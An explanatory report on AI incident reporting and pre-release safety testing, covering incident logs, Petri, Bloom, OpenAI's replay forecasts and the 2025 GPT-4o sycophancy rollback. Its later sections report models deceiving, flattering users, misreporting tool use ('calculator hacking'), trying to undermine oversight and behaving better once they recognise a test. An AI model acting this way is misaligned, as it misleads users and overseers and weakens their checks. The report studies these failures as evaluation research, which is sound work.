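# User reports and proactive testing in AI safety review, and when logged incidents lead to change

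## How a safety problem is found, logged and acted on

Companies that release AI models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, keep finding faults in them for as long as people use them. Staff find some faults by testing a model before release. They learn of others when employees or hired experts read the model's answers, when software scans live conversations, or when somebody complains. The company may only log the fault in a database, or it may retrain the model or adopt a new rule about what it will release. Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from computer security, aviation and health care, where organisations have collected reports of failures for decades.

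Broadly defined, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, uses a similar definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared existing definitions and found that they disagree on whether to include near misses. Policy bodies such as the OECD mostly count only harm that has happened, and legal definitions are narrower still.

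### One failure and four ways to find it

In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that he takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. After twenty messages about other things, he asks what would help a sore back, and the chatbot recommends ibuprofen every day for two weeks. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. The failure is hard to spot because the same answer would be unremarkable for most people with a sore back.

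Proactive testing could reveal the problem before any patient encounters it. Testers look for failures that nobody has reported yet by running the model through written or simulated scenarios and grading the answers. This model would pass a scenario that asks only about back pain, but fail one that mentions warfarin at the start and the sore back twenty messages later. Testing would catch the problem only if someone had thought to write the longer scenario. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes tests that cover clear violations of the company's usage policy, ambiguous contexts and long conversations. AI models grade the answers, and people check the grades. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, is also a form of proactive testing.

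Developers can't write a test for every scenario. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that new abilities may emerge after release and that people use general-purpose models in so many fields that the possible harms vary greatly. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that many risks depend so heavily on context that they may appear only once a model is in use. The man's prescription is an example of such context.

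In staff review, employees or contracted experts assess a model before release or flagged cases afterwards. A pharmacist who read the whole conversation would spot the drug interaction in seconds, but getting the conversation to a pharmacist is difficult. The outside specialists Anthropic lists work on terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health, and could all easily miss it.

Automated monitoring is software that scans live use and flags conversations or actions that may break a rule or cause harm. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside the conversation, each a model trained or prompted to detect one type of violation. When a classifier flags something, the system can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a few cases, stop the answer. A classifier for malware or self-harm would not flag a polite paragraph about ibuprofen. One that flagged all medical advice would catch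 it, but would also flag many harmless conversations that somebody would have to read.

Monitoring is proactive in that the software can flag a problem before anyone complains. But it acts after release, so unless the system blocks the ibuprofen answer as the model produces it, the man will have read it by the time the software flags it. Some developers also keep testing after launch, but tests use made-up patients, while monitoring covers real ones.

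A user report is a complaint, flag, rating or message sent to the developer by someone who used the system or was affected by it. The man has no reason to send one, because the advice sounds sensible, but his daughter, who is a nurse, might. She would also have to pick the right form. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which audited the existing forms, lists one from OpenAI for users and developers of its systems, a bug bounty platform run by Mozilla, and public repositories that collect failures across many companies. If she writes to a repository, the developer learns of the case only when somebody passes it on or looks for it there.

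Microsoft has the best figures on how often people, rather than monitoring software, report incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents that the company logged between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Of their reports, 6.6% were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those from automated monitors.

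These numbers are only a rough guide to safety problems. Most of the incidents were outages, slow responses and failed deployments. Bad output from a working model made up 14.5% of the serious cases that the researchers studied in depth, though they say users often reported this kind. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other products. Better monitors may have narrowed the gap since. A monitor that counts failed requests would still not flag the ibuprofen answer, because the request succeeded.

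### From a log entry to a changed rule

Security engineers have a standard sequence for handling an incident: detect it, limit its impact, restore normal operation, and make a repeat less likely. *AIR* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, traces this sequence to guidance from the US standards agency NIST and the international body ISO. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds a preparation step and asks developers to decide when they will share an incident with regulators, partners and trusted peers. A finer division into eight stages is more useful for judging whether a report changed anything, and the nurse's complaint can go through all of them.

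First, somebody enters the problem in the incident log, which is the developer's record of what was observed and what was done. They have to decide how many incidents to log, because four hundred people on warfarin may have received the same advice. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. Then the company acknowledges the complaint. The acknowledgement can be an automatic email, so the nurse cannot tell from it whether anyone has read what she wrote.

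Triage is sorting flags and reports by urgency and sending each to someone who can act. Reports from people are harder to route than alerts from machines. At Microsoft, Chen and colleagues found that 90.7% of monitor-detected incidents went to the correct team at the first attempt, while 14.3% of those detected by people had to move to another team. A monitor's ticket names the failing service, whereas a nurse might report only that the chatbot nearly killed her father. There can also be too many reports to handle. *Acting between guidelines and reality*, an interview study of hospital managers, found that they wanted to analyse and answer every report but had too many, so they left the ones they regarded as minor unattended. A reviewer in a hurry could dismiss a report such as "wrong painkiller suggested" as minor when it describes a serious danger.

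Containment is a quick step that stops the harm without removing its cause. The developer might add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, so that every answer about painkillers tells the user to ask a pharmacist. If a recent update introduced the fault, the developer might return to the previous version, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update to GPT-4o. A fix removes or reduces the cause. In this case, the developer might train the model further so that it still takes account of a prescription twenty messages after the user mentioned it.

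Companies can leave a problem contained but unrepaired for a long time, partly because containment works. Chen and colleagues traced 21.5% of the serious Microsoft incidents to bugs in code, but engineers ended only 7.6% of the incidents by changing code. They ended 15.2% by rolling back to an earlier state and 22.4% with improvised steps. Some of the remaining incidents needed a repair to a setting or to hardware instead. Engineers may also have made repairs later, since the figures cover only how they got the service running again under time pressure. An incident marked "mitigated" may therefore be either contained or repaired.

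The developer then turns the nurse's case into a regression test, which it reruns on later versions to see whether the failure has returned. A policy change goes further and alters the written rule, threshold or procedure used for later decisions. For example, the company might require a pharmacist to review long medical conversations before it releases any new model.

The last stage is to alert the people who received the same advice, rival developers whose models may make the same mistake, and sometimes the authorities, though this can happen earlier. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime (2025)* describes a hypothetical case in which a developer discovers that someone has used its system to write phishing messages aimed at an electricity grid. The developer telephones a government agency within six hours, and the agency and the grid's operators then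 contain the threat. The analysis of causes and any recommended changes to the developer's safeguards come afterwards.

Safety researchers in other fields have studied where this sequence breaks down. In *Designing System Reforms*, Goode, Read and colleagues (2016) describe learning from incidents as a cycle of reporting, analysis, decision, implementation and follow-up, in which a failure at any step spoils the result. They also report researchers' concern that there is little evidence that organisations use incident data for prevention. They attribute this partly to investigation manuals, which explain at length how to find causes but give little guidance on designing a remedy. *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, a health care study, cites research showing that investigators spend surprisingly little time on recommendations.

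Staff in *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* also said they had plenty of data on what went wrong but were poor at turning it into improvement, and one called the process "a tick box exercise". *Closing investigations*, on the English health system, found that rigid deadlines can make this worse by pushing organisations to finish an inquiry rather than learn from it. *Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents* warns that circulating information about accidents does not always change unsafe practice, so someone has to go back and check whether it has.

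Unlike hospitals and building sites, AI developers can update every copy of a hosted model at once. This makes it easier to deploy a fix, but it doesn't help when nobody has triaged the complaint.

### What it means to say that an incident led to change

A company could truthfully tell the nurse that her complaint "led to change" at almost any of these stages. After triage, a particular employee has the case. After containment, users see a warning, but the model is as unreliable as before. After a fix, the model behaves differently, at least in conversations like her father's. Only a policy change can affect decisions about future models, and the company may not follow the new policy. Anyone who hears the claim needs to ask which of these changes the company means.

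It is also hard to show that a logged incident led to a change. Suppose the next version of the chatbot, released in the autumn, warns warfarin users against taking ibuprofen. Engineers may have trained it on the nurse's case, or it may be better at long conversations for unrelated reasons. *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of workshop slides from Carnegie Mellon University, identifies data updates, retraining and responses to earlier incidents as moments when something can go wrong in a system, and adds that observers struggle to work out causes from the behaviour they can see. The same difficulty applies to improvements. A regression test would show that the failure has gone, but to show that the fix removed it, engineers would have to compare two versions that differ only in the fix.

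Testing the model cannot show whether a complaint prompted a decision, because that depends on why people made the decision. The useful evidence is a dated record linking the complaint's log entry to the decision, and some sign that the work was not already planned.

A safety change that follows a critical report was not necessarily caused by it. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI announced tighter limits on what teenagers can learn from ChatGPT about firearms. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026), published by Engadget, reports that the limits apply even if a question "appears harmless". *OpenAI va limita accesul adolescenților la informații despre arme pe ChatGPT*, published by the Romanian news agency Mediafax and drawing on Reuters, says the announcement came amid growing scrutiny of chatbots' risks to young people and of companies' role in detecting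 threats. It also mentions a report from earlier that month in which the non-profit Common Sense Media found that the teenage version of ChatGPT often alerted parents too late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The new limits could have resulted from public pressure, that report, a case in OpenAI's own log, a plan already under way, or several of these together. They did not take effect when OpenAI announced them, but were to start over the following weeks.

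In one case, Anthropic links a finding more clearly to a change. Before it launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its evaluators concluded that the tool could make spam easier to produce and spread. The company writes that, "in response", it built new detection methods and an option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. This is the company's own account, but it gives outsiders something specific to ask about.

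### What eleven developers publish

Outsiders know about these arrangements mostly from documents that developers choose to release. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety and security frameworks of eleven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They marked each practice as explicitly present, as ambiguous or lacking operational detail, or as not mentioned. The table shows the number of each mark for six practices.

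| Practice | Explicit | Ambiguous | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | 6 | 0 | 5 (Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, xAI) |
| Bug bounties | 8 | 2 | 1 (G42) |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 (Anthropic, Magic, Meta, NVIDIA) |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Escalation and whistleblowing | 4 | 2 | 5 (Amazon, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA) |
| Red teaming | 5 | 6 | 0 |

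Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, appear more often than reporting channels, so a security researcher is more likely than an ordinary user to find a documented way to report a problem. Clear ways for staff to escalate concerns are rarer still, appearing in only four frameworks. Every company at least mentions red teaming and monitoring of outputs, but about half don't say how these work. About half describe a dedicated arrangement for responding to incidents.

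Sidhu and colleagues state that their survey covers published frameworks, not internal practice. Their table records no mention of user monitoring for Anthropic. Anthropic does describe summarising activity to find suspicious accounts and comparing spikes in an account's use with normal patterns, but in a blog post rather than in its framework. The marks also involve some judgement. Magic gets "no mention" for reporting channels, although the survey's notes describe a web form that security researchers can use to report vulnerabilities to the company. The survey marks xAI's bug bounties as ambiguous, although the notes say that its disclosure programme includes them.

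The table could also overstate what a company does, and that error would matter more. A company can describe a reporting channel in full and never respond to the reports it receives, and the table doesn't show how many reports came in or how many led to a fix. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists among the insights from its discussions that response capacity "exists on paper only". That is the participants' opinion, not a measurement, but an outsider could not refute it from the survey's summaries of the eleven frameworks.

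## Testing a model before release

Anthropic and OpenAI have described in research papers and blog posts how they test models before release. A developer can ask the model a fixed list of questions and score the answers. It can have a second model act out a scenario with the model being tested. It can also replay conversations that people had with an earlier model and see how the new one would have replied.

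### Fixed questions and a scoring rule

For a fixed test, testers write the questions, run the model on each one, score the answers by a set rule and report the share that fail. To catch the warfarin mistake, a pharmacist might write 200 questions from patients who mention a prescription and then ask about something else. An answer fails if it recommends a drug that interacts dangerously with the prescription. A person or another model has to grade these answers, whereas software can check a mathematics answer against a key.

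A developer can compare versions of a model by asking each one the same questions. It can also change a single word in a question to see whether the answer changes. For example, in a question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, it can replace warfarin with a drug that is safe to take with ibuprofen.

According to Anthropic, fixed tests go out of date because the questions can end up in the training data of later models, and because models can improve until the questions no longer measure anything of interest. A low failure rate on a fixed test also doesn't show how often the model will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI takes its "Challenging Prompts" from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared results on these prompts with what happened after release.

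Test results often did not match live use. On the extremism prompts, every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 scored 0.0% unsafe. In live use, Williams and colleagues found that extremist content rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1, fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and reached 4.6 with GPT-5.4. For violent crime, GPT-5.1 had a higher unsafe rate than GPT-5 on the test prompts (4.1% against 1.8%) but a lower rate in live use (19.7 per 100,000 replies against 35.2).

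### Using one model to test another

Writing test questions by hand is slow, especially when a researcher has to script whole conversations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool that automates longer conversations. The researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a scenario in plain language. For the warfarin case, the researcher might instruct the tool to play the patient, mention his prescription, chat about his garden, and then bring up his sore back.

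A model that Anthropic calls the auditor then writes the system prompt and the user's messages. If the tested model tries to use a tool, such as a web search, the auditor makes up the result. The auditor responds to each answer, and if an approach isn't working, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model then picks out key passages from the transcript and scores the whole transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Anthropic has used Petri to look for deception and other unwanted tendencies in every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

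In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models from several developers. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each model under test. The auditors drew out deception, help with crimes and attempts to undermine oversight. Some models came across apparent wrongdoing at a fictional company and tried to report it to outsiders. They sometimes did this even when the company was only dumping clean water into the ocean, which Anthropic took as a sign that they were partly responding to the way the story was set up. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Many scenarios were not designed to provoke the behaviour that a given score measures, so the average is a poor measure of how common that behaviour is.

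*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool for measuring a behaviour that researchers have already identified. The researcher describes the behaviour, and a model expands this into an account of how it might appear. Models then invent scenarios that could trigger the behaviour, run them with the model under test and score the transcripts from 1 to 10. A score of 7 or more counts as an occurrence. The team measured four behaviours in 16 models, including agreement with a user's delusions, and ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour.

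A developer could use Petri to discover that a model loses track of prescriptions, and Bloom to estimate how often it does so across several hundred scenarios. However, Gupta and colleagues consider Bloom less suitable where an answer is objectively right or wrong, because the judge may not be able to check it. For example, a judge that lacked information about the drug interaction would not flag the ibuprofen advice.

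### How reliable the judges are

Gupta and colleagues checked the judges in Bloom by scoring 40 transcripts by hand and comparing their scores with those of several models. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two judges rank the transcripts in the same order and around 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at both ends of the scale. The sample was small, though, and the researchers had refined their instructions after looking at these two models' mistakes.

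A high correlation does not mean a low error rate, because a judge could rank the transcripts correctly but score them all two points too high, which would push many harmless ones over the threshold of 7.

The team also tested Bloom on models with known faults. They wrote system prompts that gave a model one of ten odd habits, such as flattery or growing more cheerful as a conversation went on, and hid those prompts from the judge. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one in nine of the ten cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often.

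Petri's judges were not perfectly consistent. When Anthropic had a judge score the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models were closer to theirs. As an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the model under test about 10% of the time.

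When a failure is rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases even if its error rate is small. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. The judge would raise about 100 false alarms for those 10 real cases, so someone has to check the flags before the developer can quote a failure rate.

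### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's replay method starts from what people have already asked, so nobody has to invent a scenario. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They sample recent conversations with an existing model, after software has removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
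4. A grader model counts each known kind, and the rate becomes the forecast for live use.
5. After release, the same grader goes through live conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

They applied this to four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour. The data came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. The data excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those.

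OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7. Replay was also better than the Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues found that, among 13 cases in which the live rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 and the prompts in 7.

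Replay had more trouble beating a very simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in the categories a developer most needs to know about, those where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of 11.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model and concluded that it would have revealed the problem before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common fault that they already knew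 about.

OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning recorded in advance. According to the paper, the team registered a first set before release, then improved its method and registered a new set after release but before looking at the live results. The team couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to those results, but they came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release GPT-5.4. The team also corrected errors after seeing the results, and no longer treats its comparison with the Challenging Prompts as confirmatory.

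A forecast can also look accurate when it is wrong, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the live rate. If the grader overlooks some type of failure, that failure will be missing from both.

Replay could test a new model on a twenty-message conversation like the one about warfarin, even if nobody had thought to test that situation. The bad advice might still go unnoticed, because none of the 20 categories covers mistaken medical advice. The closest is "fabricated facts", which applies only if the model's own reasoning indicates that a claim is false.

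Outsiders, who lack access to OpenAI's private conversations, can replay public ones instead. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a model fails in one conversation out of 100,000. Each test conversation then has a 0.99999 chance of going well. The chance that 10,000 independent ones all go well is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5%, so the tests have only about a 9.5% chance of showing the failure even once. If people then have 100 million conversations with the model, about 1,000 of them will include the failure.

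A clean set of tests still puts a limit on how common the failure could be. Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the rate at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke, set this equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, all *n* tests would come back clean less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the rate.

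| Number of tests | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure at least once | Upper bound if no test fails, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 30 |
| 200,000 | 86% | 1.5 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3 |

A developer with 10,000 clean tests can't rule out a rate of 30 per 100,000. Over 100 million conversations, that would mean 30,000 failures.

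The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 80%, the bound rises to 3.75/*n*. Repeating the same scenarios also weakens the result, because the tests are no longer independent. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, some consistently brought out the behaviour and others consistently failed to. Ten thousand runs of those 50 scenarios would give a precise estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in them, but little information about other scenarios.

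OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of failure takes more cases than counting a known one. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 live conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed the audit would detect any that appeared at least ten times, which let them rule out only new failures more common than about one in 35,000. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would have appeared about seven times, too few to be sure of catching it.

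### What more tests cannot cure

More tests help only with the kinds of conversation they include. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so its testing tool, Petri, relied on people for ideas. People can overlook a whole type of failure, as OpenAI did when it released its 2025 update to GPT-4o without a specific test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Replaying past conversations with a new model reduces this problem but can't remove it, because those conversations cover only what people asked an older model.

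In a replayed long conversation, the old model wrote all the earlier replies and the new one writes only the last, so testers could also easily miss a fault that builds up as the new model and the user respond to each other. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found that this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. However, they forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage unhealthy emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 32.1. Their results do not show whether conversation length contributed to this underestimate.

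A model's behaviour can improve as a conversation gets longer. Gupta and colleagues tested whether models favour their own work when judging between options, and found that this bias tended to fall after the first reply, because the model could re-evaluate the options.

Test results can also become unreliable when a developer changes the product but not the model, for example by adding a tool or rewriting the system prompt. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live one. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

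Agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, are especially hard to test realistically. If a developer lets an unreleased agent act on live systems, the test may cause the harm it was supposed to predict, as some tests in 2026 did. Williams and colleagues instead used another model to simulate the software's responses. They showed a third model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

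### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test because it recognises the test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports a September 2025 study with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The researchers looked for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In 26 evaluations covering more than 180 artificial environments, covert actions then fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

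The trained models also recognised tests more often. To see whether this mattered, the researchers edited the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Covert actions rose when the researchers removed remarks about being tested and fell when they added such remarks, so some of the improvement may have come from models noticing the test. On conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, the training cut deception by much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%, although OpenAI cautions that it measured this differently. The artificial environments gave models opportunities to deceive that they rarely have in ordinary use, so the percentages do not measure how often ChatGPT deceives people.

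Besides training against deception, training meant to improve models' abilities can also increase their reasoning about tests and oversight. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes such an increase.

Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 recognizes tests. They showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The copy was asked directly and often relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions, which makes the high rates less alarming. Without being asked, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was in a safety test in 26.8% of the tests for scheming, 1.2% of those for cheating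 on tasks, and 0.018% of real conversations.

Simulated users differ from real ones in many small ways that can reveal a test. Anthropic found that Petri's auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a filter that checks each of the auditor's moves and has it rewritten if it seems implausible. The filter and more realistic seed instructions together cut the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic does not know how much these changes reduced recognition that the models did not state.

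Anthropic had made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and as a side effect some models missed them altogether. A model that misses the opportunity can pass the test without ever having to decide whether to misbehave. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also built on Petri to make tests more realistic, by simulating a coding agent working inside an AI company.

### Harms that cannot wait for a report

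The case for scenario testing is strongest when the harm is rare and severe. The rate of a harm is the chance that a dangerous situation arises multiplied by the chance that the model fails in that situation. Testers can create the situation deliberately and measure only how often the model fails in it, whereas replay and live monitoring depend on the situation arising in real use.

If one conversation in 10 million contains a cleverly disguised request for help with a poisoning, a replay of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including such a request. If the model helps half the time, testing it on twenty written versions of the request would almost certainly expose the failure. User reports would be little help, since a poisoner has no reason to report a model that gave them what they wanted, and the victim is unlikely to know that a chatbot was involved. For harms like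 this, OpenAI still considers red teaming and targeted tests necessary alongside replay.

Artificial scenarios do not show the tester how often a situation arises, and a model may recognise them more easily than replayed conversations. As a compromise, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimated rate for the skewed sample. They acknowledge that this could still miss dangers that come with a new model's abilities, because the old conversations may contain nothing that would reveal those dangers.

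## Staff judgement in the decision to release

Once the test results are in, company staff decide whether to release the model. Some of them have spent days talking to it and may have noticed problems that no test measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such decision in unusual detail, because the company got it wrong.

### Who reviews a model and who can stop it

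In spring 2025, OpenAI had four main sources of evidence about an update to ChatGPT. Staff ran fixed tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. They also ran safety tests covering malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experts inside the company talked to the model at length, in what they called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's.

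The experts were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. They read whole answers, so they could notice a fault that nobody had thought to measure. The A/B test gave the company only overall figures, such as the share of replies that got a thumbs-up.

Only some of this evidence could stop a launch. A model that failed the main safety tests could not be released. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but mostly used those results to track progress. It had no rule for cases where the experts disliked a model that had passed everything else. In its account, OpenAI writes that "we" decided to launch and doesn't name anyone who had the final say.

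Staff can also judge that a bad score doesn't matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that one version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on a test of sexually exploitative content. Researchers read the answers and decided that the violations were not severe, and OpenAI released the model while promising improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* reports that staff traced a low score for hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which the company's policy allows. Both judgements seem reasonable, but staff should be able to challenge good scores in the same way.

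### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH, and were more likely to come back every day.

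Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the reporters that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some testers were more concerned about tone and style and others felt the behaviour was slightly off. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal review. The difference matters because someone could have tested in an afternoon whether the model flattered people, whereas a manager can do little with a report that it feels off.

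OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec already included an instruction to avoid it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI's update scored well in tests, but some experts were uneasy about it. The company launched it because trial users liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.

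Users began complaining almost immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more worrying behaviour, including fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

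The previous version, GG, dated from late March and was also somewhat sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's leaders had also been getting strange emails since March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The rollback contained the worst of the problem, but it returned hundreds of millions of people to GG.

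### How users' approval became part of the cause

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer.

The April update added a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

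A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can write a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.6. Users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the total rewards are:

candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

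flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The candid answer wins as long as *w* is below one third. At a weight of one quarter, it scores 0.725 and the flattering answer scores 0.675, so an engineer who tested this change alone would see no problem. Now suppose another training change makes the primary signal more lenient, so it gives the flattering answer 0.7. That change would also be harmless alone, because 0.7 is still less than 0.8. With both changes, the flattering answer scores 0.75 and wins. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes the same pattern, in which each change looked beneficial individually but the combination may have tipped the balance toward flattery.

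Nathan Lambert (2025), who writes about how companies train language models, thinks the new signal was too easy to exploit. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, he argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards will optimize the simplest one. He also passes on researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. That person may be the least able to judge it. The man on warfarin might well give a thumbs-up to the advice to take ibuprofen, since it's clear, friendly and exactly what he asked for.

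The A/B test had the same weakness, because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings after training the model to earn better ones. A good result was therefore likely whether the model had become more helpful or only more flattering. The experts' unease was more independent evidence, because nobody had trained the model to please them in particular.

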